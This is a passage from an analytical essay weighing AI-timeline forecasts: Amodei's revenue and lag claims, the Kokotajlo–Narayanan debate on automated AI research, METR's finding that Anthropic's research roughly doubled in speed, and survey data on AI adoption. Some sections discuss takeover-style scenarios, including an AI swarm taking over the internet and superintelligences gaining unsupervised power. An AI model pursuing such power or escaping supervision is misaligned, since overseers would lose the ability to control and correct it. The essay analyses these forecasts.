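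Both parts of Amodei's position suit his company. Short timelines attract investors, and a lag explains why the revenue has not arrived yet. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he is one of seven co-founders who together were to hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters after the company went public. But he also told Patel things that do not help him raise money, including that his models were not AGI and that revenue might lag by as much as five years. Those statements deserve more trust than his hunch about the date.

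### Since the interview

Within three months, growth had exceeded Anthropic's plans, whereas Amodei had feared it would fall short. "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," he told Anthropic's developer conference in May, as VentureBeat reported, "and yet we saw 80x." That figure annualizes first-quarter growth, so revenue and usage had roughly tripled in three months.

The company ran short of computing power, as companies usually do when they plan around a pessimistic scenario. Fortune (2026) describes how it came to rent capacity from Elon Musk, a rival. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports months of capacity problems and asks whether they were why Claude Code had got worse for some users. For that quarter at least, the shortage of computing power held back adoption more than legal departments did.

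Anthropic has since committed to far more computing, but not on the scale that Amodei called ruinous. The commitments in its amended filing of November 2026 total $900.9 billion, close to his trillion, but they run to 2045. EconoTimes puts the amount due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion. On the growth paths in the table above, revenue over those 12 months would be about $220 billion at tenfold growth and $83 billion at fivefold. Either would cover the amount due, but fivefold growth would leave little for other costs.

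Anthropic still faces the risk he described. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of this money however little its customers use, while many of them can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts, in effect paying them to share the risk that adoption will be slow.

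Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes Amodei as also saying in May that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people do the other 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. This assumes that a firm that has bought the tools also reorganises around that last tenth and finds customers for ten times the output. Narayanan expects those changes to take decades. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. Lichtenberg wondered whether Amodei had changed his mind about job losses or had found that optimism was better politics.

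By September he was stressing both the speed of adoption and its lag. On stage with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, he said that the pace of AI's spread through the economy had surprised him, according to Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Anthropic-CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Yet he estimated that people were using only 5 to 10 per cent of AI's potential, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in RT en Español's *CEO de Anthropic revela qué porcentaje de las capacidades de la IA* (2026). He came closer to blaming slow adoption here than he had with Patel. The setting may have encouraged this, since Salesforce was extending a deal to put Claude in its products.

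Even if the estimate is right, the lag could be short or long. On the logistic curve, going from 5 or 10 per cent to half takes 15 to 20 years at the slow speed used earlier (k = 0.15) and 18 months to two years at the fast one (k = 1.5), so Narayanan could accept Amodei's figure without changing his forecast.

A few days before, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down. AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports his warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm that took over the entire internet. Someone who privately expected to wait ten years would have little reason to ask for a slowdown. But critics have dismissed similar earlier warnings as a way to create excitement, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Amodei hoped a slowdown would give safety research an extra year or two, about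 as long as the lag he had described to Patel. If firms kept adopting existing models in the meantime, they would have done some of the legal reviews and rollouts before the geniuses arrived, which would shorten the lag that followed.

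## Whether AI companies can automate research before the economy changes

Kokotajlo accepts most of what Narayanan says about slow adoption. In their June 2025 debate on Bankless, Narayanan predicted that the world of 2027 would look more or less like the world of 2025. Kokotajlo agreed and said adoption had gone at about the speed he expected. But he thinks the decisive changes will happen inside a few AI companies, where slow adoption by hospitals and law firms can't delay them.

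His argument runs like this:

1. AI systems take over the coding at an AI company, which speeds up its research.
2. Faster research produces systems that can do the rest of the research as well.
3. Research speeds up again and produces superintelligence.
4. Perhaps a million copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, transform the economy in about a year.

In *AI 2027*, the first three steps take up all of 2027 and the fourth begins in 2028. By the time of the debate, Kokotajlo expected everything to happen about a year later. He thinks superintelligence would still need real-world data and face physical bottlenecks, but he expects it to need less data than people do and to get through the bottlenecks faster.

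If he is right, adoption figures are very weak evidence of how close the transformation is, because both men expect the figures to look ordinary until superintelligence exists. Useful evidence would have to come from inside the AI companies.

### How the research speed-up reached 25

Kokotajlo estimated that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI systems were slightly better than the best human researchers. A year's work would then take about two weeks. He called the calculation hasty. He and his co-authors had combined several methods and then lowered the result to be cautious.

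For one method, they asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. Suppose AI researchers think 30 times faster than people, but the company has no more chips than before. Each hour of thought then comes with only a thirtieth of the computing, so

research speed-up = 30 / (slowdown from having 1/30 of the computing)

Kokotajlo didn't give the poll's answer in the debate, but one can work out what it would have to be.

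| Slowdown with 1/30 of the computing | Research speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 |
| 3 times | 10 |
| 5 times | 6 |
| 10 times | 3 |

To get 25 from this method alone, a laboratory that lost 97 per cent of its computing would have to keep working at more than 80 per cent of its old speed. That is hard to believe, since AI companies spend billions of dollars on chips. Much of the 25 must therefore come from elsewhere. Kokotajlo mentioned a second method, which was to go through the research process, look for savings and combine them. Better researchers would presumably waste less computing, because they would choose better experiments and abandon bad ones sooner. This is a reasonable guess, but such researchers don't exist yet.

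The poll is weak evidence too, since few people have ever run a laboratory on a thirtieth of its chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised similar problems with a survey at Anthropic when it reviewed one of the company's risk reports in May 2026. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because its earlier research had shown that such answers can be badly calibrated (METR, 2026).

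Still, the argument would hold with a speedup of less than 25 times. At five times the old speed, a decade of research would take two years, much less than the couple of decades Narayanan gives the economy to adapt.

### How twenty years became one

Kokotajlo reached his estimate of one year by taking the time American factories needed to convert to wartime production and dividing it by three to five. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, and production peaked in 1944. Measured from that call to the peak, the conversion took about four years. A fifth to a third of that is 10 to 16 months, which is consistent with his estimate.

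The weaker part is the factor of three to five, which he bases on SpaceX being about five times as fast as Boeing. He expects superintelligence to outdo SpaceX because in many fields, some very good people finish a job in half the time a typical professional needs, and the best finish it in a quarter. He would suspect that a hard limit was near if the top performers were bunched together, but when they are this spread out, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay just above the best person so far.

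This is a good argument that something could be faster than SpaceX, but not for any particular estimate of how much faster. The comparison also rests on only two companies, SpaceX and Boeing, chosen after SpaceX had done very well. SpaceX could build its factories and write its contracts from scratch, while Boeing already had old ones. Some of the gap therefore comes from SpaceX being new, an advantage that superintelligent managers would not automatically get if they took over existing firms.

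Kokotajlo's scenario also requires new chip and robot factories. TSMC broke ground on its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there about three and a half years later, in late 2024. At three to five times that speed, a similar factory would take 8 to 14 months. The first new chips would then arrive at about the time the transformation was due to finish, so the superintelligence would have to do most of the work on existing chips.

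Kokotajlo and Narayanan are also partly predicting different events. When the hosts asked about 2030, Kokotajlo described special economic zones full of new mines, factories and data centres, which together could keep growing even if every human were sidelined. He expected them to reach this point perhaps a little less than a year after superintelligence. Even after so large a change, schools and hospitals outside the zones could be running much as before. Narayanan's estimate of a couple of decades is for reorganising ordinary work.

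Kokotajlo also said the transformation would take more than a year and be much more gradual if the government refused to create the zones and kept regulating the companies.

### Whether the slowest task sets the pace

Narayanan replied that one fast worker isn't enough to make an organisation fast. If a surgeon operated twice as quickly as a colleague but everything around the operation stayed the same, the hospital would hardly treat more patients. He said people had once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times more productive by saving trips to the library, but looking up facts was only one step of the work. The slowest task becomes the bottleneck in a job, as does the least productive sector in an economy.

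Kokotajlo answered that people can sometimes find a way around a bottleneck. He also pointed out that his comparison of SpaceX with Boeing already includes bottlenecks. To build a rocket, a company has to design it, test it, buy and install the equipment, and fix an assembly line that never works the first time. If SpaceX is five times faster than Boeing, it is five times faster at all of these steps combined.

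This is a strong reply, because Narayanan's surgeon is one part of a hospital, while SpaceX is a whole company. But the comparison covers only delays within a company's control. SpaceX has to wait for launch licences like everyone else, and good management shortens that wait only a little.

Narayanan also doubted that superintelligence would be much better than people at most things. He argued that people lose to computers at chess because they can't calculate enough moves, but that writing has other limits. Readers disagree about what is good, writers lack facts that someone would have to discover by experimenting on people, and a text can be only so persuasive. He thought law and medicine were like writing, so an "army" of superintelligences would make them only slightly more efficient.

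However, he made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem", and perhaps for purely robotic tasks. Kokotajlo's argument depends most on these two fields. If AI research is more like chess than like writing, the first three steps can go ahead even if AI does little to improve the law, and robots can then build much of what the fourth step requires.

### Capability and power

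Narayanan's most general reply is that a system's capability does not automatically give it power, by which he means what people permit it to do, such as own property, control money or act without supervision. Kokotajlo had compared superintelligence to an alien species that was slightly better than the best humans at everything, landed with a population of a million and doubled every six months. The aliens would outnumber humanity after 13 doublings, or six and a half years. Narayanan said that people would be choosing to let an AI population grow like this, and that they didn't have to.

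Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are different things, but he expects power to follow soon after capability because of rivalry with China. He imagined Narayanan writing op-eds in 2028 against letting superintelligences run factories, and the president shouting him down.

Narayanan expects organisations to keep supervising the AI they use, because removing supervision would bring a large risk for a slight gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo thinks the gain would be massive in many fields. Their disagreement about power therefore stems partly from their disagreement about capability. A bank that loses 5 per cent of its output to supervision can easily absorb the loss. But if a rival with unsupervised AI could do five times as much work for the same money, the bank would struggle to compete unless the law required the rival to supervise its systems too.

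The distinction also helps less against the first three steps than against the fourth. An AI company doesn't need a hospital's permission to let AI do its research. It both develops and uses the system, so it can grant whatever access it likes. Narayanan said that what the AI companies did mattered much less to him than to Kokotajlo, which makes sense if superintelligence can have large effects only through other organisations. Kokotajlo wants to intervene earlier, because he thinks the political fight would be nearly hopeless once superintelligence existed, and he said he would probably retire at that point. Narayanan said he would retire even sooner, if national policy came to revolve around the race to AGI.

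### Whether AI can learn enough inside the laboratory

The feedback claim, that slow deployment also slows capability, challenges Kokotajlo's argument more directly. If AI has to learn from real organisations, no company can complete the first three steps by itself. Narayanan had defended this idea two months before the Bankless debate, in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who was then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy and is now at METR. Asterisk published the conversation as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025).

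An agent that books travel, for example, has to encounter real failures before it can learn to avoid them. This takes time because the company must wait for the failures to happen, and customers may not want to use the agent while it is still making mistakes. Narayanan thought the agent could learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each one, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

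Cotra replied that skills might transfer from areas where data is easy to get. A company could train a model on games, code and simulated tasks until it was very good at learning, and the model might then need little real experience of any particular job. In her example, 10 million practice runs in video games might cut the number of examples a model needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If 1,000 copies each completed ten real tasks a day, they would need nearly three years to collect 10 million examples but only one day to collect 10,000. So the speed limit could be severe or negligible, depending on how well skills transfer.

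Neither Narayanan nor Cotra had good evidence on this question. Narayanan said it would count against his view if someone developed a real-world ability mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable shopping agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra suspected that agents were unreliable because they lacked one or two particular abilities, such as noticing their own errors. If agents gained those abilities, developers might not need to collect huge amounts of data for each job.

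An AI company can learn to automate AI research unusually easily in-house, because its own staff are the customers, produce real tasks every day, and can tolerate mistakes that a bank could not. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mostly for this research and make only enough money from products to keep going. They might see little reason to struggle to build a good personal assistant now if it would be much easier to build later. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to come from deployment. He also said the companies had already put far more effort into products than they had hoped to.

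Cotra pointed out that she and Narayanan were also asking different questions. Replacing every job with AI would take a long time, because it depends on the most cautious users in medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first explosive effects would appear, and the answer could be "inside an AI company, soon" even if Narayanan was right about everything else.

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the AI companies and finding that AI systems had risen to the level of team leaders, handled purchasing and moved significant sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

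### What the two camps agreed in November 2025

That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published their joint essay in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, meaning AI that matches top humans. Until then, they expected that whenever AI automated one part of AI research, another part would become the bottleneck. Research would speed up "but not dramatically so", and industries would hand over tasks to AI gradually.

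They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or would no longer be useful. This concession is smaller than it looks because it follows partly from the definition of strong AGI. When earlier machines took over a task, people moved to other tasks. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks, so this pattern could not continue.

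The word "deployed" also leaves room for disagreement. Kokotajlo expects deployment to follow quickly, while Narayanan thinks people can refuse it. But the essay makes it harder to read Narayanan's position as a forecast that strong AGI would take decades to spread. His main disagreement with *AI 2027* is now about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research.

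They also agreed on several forecasts. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the present, with people still doing most jobs. They thought that by then AI might have passed nearly every existing benchmark but still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris.

| | Median date for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median date, November 2025 |
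|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Seven months later, Kapoor and Kokotajlo met on stage at Hard Fork Live in San Francisco. The New York Times's episode notes described their dispute as one between diffusion and acceleration. Kapoor expected AI to spread through society like a normal technology, while Kokotajlo thought an unprecedented acceleration was imminent. Put this way, both could be right for a year or two, because research might be speeding up inside the AI companies while firms elsewhere were still learning to use last year's models.

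### Whether self-improvement leads to superintelligence

In his Seoul keynote the following month, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan accepted that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement within a year, but denied that the rest of Kokotajlo's sequence would follow from it. He distinguished between recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, which people tend to conflate, and said that none of them implies any of the others. He compared AI researchers to explorers who use one name for all the islands of Hawaii, which does no harm from far away, but who need separate names once their ship gets close.

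"Recursive self-improvement" can mean different things. At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design, software tests them automatically, and the company keeps whatever works. Narayanan called this glorified hyperparameter search, a trial-and-error hunt for better settings that computers have done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI.

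He expects the near-term version to improve things that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. He is much more doubtful about creativity, because researchers don't know how to test for it. His team has begun trying to, by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that other researchers have worked on but not yet published. Those researchers can judge the agents' work, and the agents can't find the answer online.

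Narayanan also thinks superintelligence could surpass human abilities by less than people imagine. Nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless, and he believes a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. In other tasks, he says, people are limited by their knowledge and tools rather than their biology, and AI is one of those tools. He therefore compares AI working alone with people using AI, and thinks people can stay ahead.

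Narayanan is right that the four things are logically separate. But Kokotajlo's argument only requires that they are likely to happen in sequence, and it depends heavily on the ones Narayanan counts as checkable. If self-improvement cut the computation needed to run a model to a tenth, a company could run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips. The comparison with weather is also weaker for AI research than for forecasting, since nobody has shown that AI research is near any such limit. The Asterisk essay quotes Narayanan and Kapoor saying that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

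### METR's finding about Anthropic

Until late 2026 this argument had little outside evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

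Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis of the index | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
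|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

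The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. They thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up relative to their trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. One good idea can therefore raise the rate of progress without AI doing the research.

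Employees felt a much larger effect than METR measured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, employees estimated the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more. But a quick experiment may still have to wait for chips, and many experiments fail.

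Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled one reason for such a gap, which is that Amdahl's law also applies to a laboratory. If half of a laboratory's work is not coding, faster coding can at most double its output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model. If he is right, coding agents might at most roughly double output until AI also chooses the experiments. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

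Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. He also points out that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once without a lasting change of pace, though the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

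The finding supports Kokotajlo on the order of events, because AI has noticeably sped up research at a leading company at a time when Narayanan thinks most industries have barely begun to adapt. It doesn't test the later steps. A pace of 2 is far below 25, and the best evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan expected improvement. Anthropic also hasn't yet passed the test that Narayanan accepted from Cotra. The account Brinsa describes is mainly of AI helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training.

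But it does cast doubt on the joint essay's forecast that research would not speed up dramatically before strong AGI. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic stated in its amended share filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The joint essay never gave a number, though, so a doubling might not count as dramatic by its standards.

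### How far a doubling goes

If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 in the year to October 2026, whether it reached anything like 25 would depend on what happened after that.

| What happens next | When the pace reaches 25 |
|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | Never |
| It doubles every year | Mid-2030 |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | September 2027 |

The last row describes research that speeds up in proportion to the progress it has already made. The first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on. In this model the pace would become infinite after two years, so something has to slow it down before then. Cotra similarly writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

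One doubling isn't enough to establish which row is right. METR would need to measure the pace again, which may be getting harder. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

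The assessment changed some forecasts. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. A year earlier, Patel had expected even AGI to take a decade or two. The post also has a section on the many remaining sceptics.

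## What adoption and revenue figures show

Kokotajlo gives adoption figures little weight, but most of the other guests use them as evidence, often drawing opposite conclusions from the same surveys. Edelman calls AI's spread very fast based on how many people use it, while Narayanan calls it slow based on how many hours they use it, and both can be right about the numbers.

### People and hours

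The best American figures of both kinds come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Since August 2024 they have regularly surveyed a nationally representative online sample of adults aged 18 to 64. The first two rows below come from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in which they summarise their results, and the other three from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

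| What the figure counts | Late 2024, roughly | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

In a typical firm with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, about 39 would have used AI last week. They would have used it for about 250 of the firm's 4,000 working hours and saved about 90 hours. Adoption therefore looks much higher when measured by the share of employees who use AI (39 per cent) than by the share of working hours in which they use it (about 6 per cent).

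According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90 per cent of AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it daily. That makes about 15 per cent of adults daily users.

The averages only weakly support the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. If users work about as many hours as other people, they used AI for 14.5 per cent of their working time at the start and 16 per cent at the end, and the share of time it saved them stayed at a little under 6 per cent. Most of the growth in hours of AI use therefore came from new users. But new users probably start with light use, so the averages could understate any increase among people who started earlier.

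On the logistic curve, the growth in weekly users and in assisted hours each imply a k of between 0.25 and 0.3, assuming AI can eventually reach everyone and every working hour. At that rate, adoption takes 15 to 18 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and AI would help with half of all working hours by about 2036. This is roughly twice as fast as electric motors spread through factories, but much closer to that speed than to the three-year transition at k = 1.5. A lower ceiling would raise k, and better models could too.

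The figures for AI-assisted hours are rough estimates. Respondents choose from ranges, and Bick, Blandin and Deming take the midpoint between the fewest and the most assisted hours consistent with their answers. Hours saved are even harder to estimate, because respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

Counting hours also works better for chatbots than for agents. A worker who spends ten minutes setting up an agent that then runs for six hours might report ten minutes of help. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few firms are close to this, but as more of them use agents, surveys of employees' hours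 will miss more of the work agents do.

### Firms

The US Census Bureau counts firms instead. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, each of which answers once every 12 weeks for a year. One question is whether the business has used AI in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 per cent had in the period to 3 May 2026. The share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40 per cent in the information sector and 14 per cent in retail. The overall share for the second quarter was just over 21 per cent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed.

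Trends in these numbers are hard to interpret because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025 under the old question. Under the new one, the adoption rate stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May.

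Census data from late 2025 put the share of firms that had adopted AI at about 18 per cent. Allen compares this with two other figures from the same period. About 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The last figure comes from a survey of senior executives.

Adoption figures differ partly because they count different things. Suppose a town has nine firms with five employees each, none of which uses AI, and one firm with 155 employees that does. Then 10 per cent of the firms use AI, but 78 per cent of the employees work for a firm that does. If only a tenth of the large firm's staff use it, about 8 per cent of the town's workers use AI.

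Firm size explains only part of the difference. When the Census Bureau's researchers weighted firms by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the share rose from 18 to 32 per cent, still far below 78. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve note also attributes the difference to the wording of the questions, what respondents know, and possibly their wish to give an answer that sounds good. An executive may count the firm as an adopter because it has bought licences, while whoever fills in the Census form may not know that colleagues use ChatGPT.

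Firms don't expect a sudden change. In 2023 they overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI, but at the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and about that many did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks a survey of executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4 per cent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. If they are right, most further diffusion will have to happen inside firms that already use AI.

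### Why colleagues in the same job differ

Bick and his colleagues also surveyed nearly 14,000 workers about individual tasks between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. They describe AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks have a majority of workers using AI for them, and no task has more than 70 per cent.

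AI use is highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61 per cent. Nearly four in ten people who do this work don't use AI for it, although they could buy the same models as those who do. This is fairly good evidence that slow adoption keeps people from getting all they could out of today's models. If missing capabilities were the whole explanation, as Patel suggests, people doing the same task should make similar choices about using AI.

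The St. Louis Fed column suggests that the difference comes from learning. Age, education and sex explain little of it, but people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Patel could answer that a real AGI would not need its users to practice for six months. That may well be true, so the claim about today's models can be correct without telling us much about AGI.

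Rules and the consequences of mistakes also seem to affect adoption. A common method that predicts AI use from the content of people's work estimates that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17 per cent do. The economists cite sensitive records as a reason. Special education teachers, who have more freedom over how they work, use AI at about twice the predicted rate.

Depth of use also varies between firms. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical customers, and that the gap is widening. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 customers said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Narayanan would predict this, but these companies had all chosen to buy Claude, so they are not a representative sample of firms.

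### What Claude's users do with it

The Anthropic Economic Index uses software to sort a sample of conversations by task and output without showing anyone the text. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common outputs in its chat and office products were explanations (17 per cent of conversations) and documents and reports (15 per cent). About 35 per cent of weekday conversations were personal, rising to nearly half at weekends.

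A count of users doesn't measure how much work each person hands over to AI, which depends on the product they use. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that does so contains one human request.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their activity. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Claude's usage records show it doing in their occupations. Anthropic points out that the survey disproportionately reached heavy users and that few people do every task in their occupation, so the gap isn't necessarily unused capability. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women. The index is useful for learning how committed users work, but not for estimating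 how common they are.

### Computers, the internet and a free app

People who think AI is spreading quickly often compare it with the personal computer. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that nearly 40 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Only 20 per cent had used personal computers three years after their introduction. The same economists' latest summary puts generative AI use in August 2024 at 45 per cent. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, but notes that newer technologies generally spread faster than older ones.

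Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison leaves out what people once had to do before they could start using a technology. In AI as Normal Technology, they recall that people in the 1990s waited for computers to become cheaper and tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they paid for a slow connection at home. ChatGPT reached everyone at once, often on a device they already owned. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but say it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use AI for something.

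The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes the use of software that types up dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

Bick and colleagues measured the adoption of each technology from its first mass-market product. They found that people had adopted AI faster overall than computers or the internet, but only as fast as computers at work. The workplace finding supports the slow-adoption objection more than the overall finding does. Employers had to buy a costly machine for every computer user, while many AI tools cost little or nothing, so price was probably not what kept most workplaces from adopting AI faster.

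### Anthropic's 2026 and OpenAI's

Several guests prefer to judge adoption by revenue, since ticking a box in a survey takes no commitment. The Anthropic revenue figures that Amodei gave Patel grew about tenfold a year and reached $9–10 billion in 2025. That last figure is a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Sacra, a data company that draws on Anthropic's share filing, puts the revenue the company booked during 2025 at $4.6 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue for the year, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

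Anthropic then booked more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to an estimated $80 billion in the ten months to October, which is faster than tenfold a year. Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. It did slow between July and October, when the run rate rose from $65 billion to $80 billion, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.3 over a year. Because Anthropic had been short of computing power, the figures alone don't show whether the slowdown came from weaker demand or from limits on what the company could supply.

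OpenAI had a run rate of more than $40 billion in August, although Fortune (2026) warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate run rate the same way. By December, Fortune had carried a report that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating. The two companies compete for the same corporate customers, so some of Anthropic's growth may come from customers switching from OpenAI, which does not increase overall AI adoption.

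A total for the whole market avoids this problem. Azeem Azhar, who runs the research newsletter Exponential View, gave one to the economist Paul Krugman in June (Krugman (2026), *Talking With Azeem Azhar*). His team counts each dollar once, so if a customer pays OpenAI a dollar and OpenAI pays Microsoft 60 cents of it for servers, they count one dollar. They estimated that customers spent $90 billion on AI in the year to May 2026, and were spending at an annual rate of $150 billion by the end of that period. If spending grew smoothly, the annual rate must have started near $50 billion and roughly tripled in a year, which is very fast but much slower than Anthropic's growth.

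Krugman put the total at about half a per cent of GDP. The US economy is about $32 trillion, so his figure is right if Americans spent the whole total. But Azhar said only $60 billion of the $90 billion was American. If that proportion held, American spending would be nearer a third of a per cent of GDP.

### Besiroglu's thresholds

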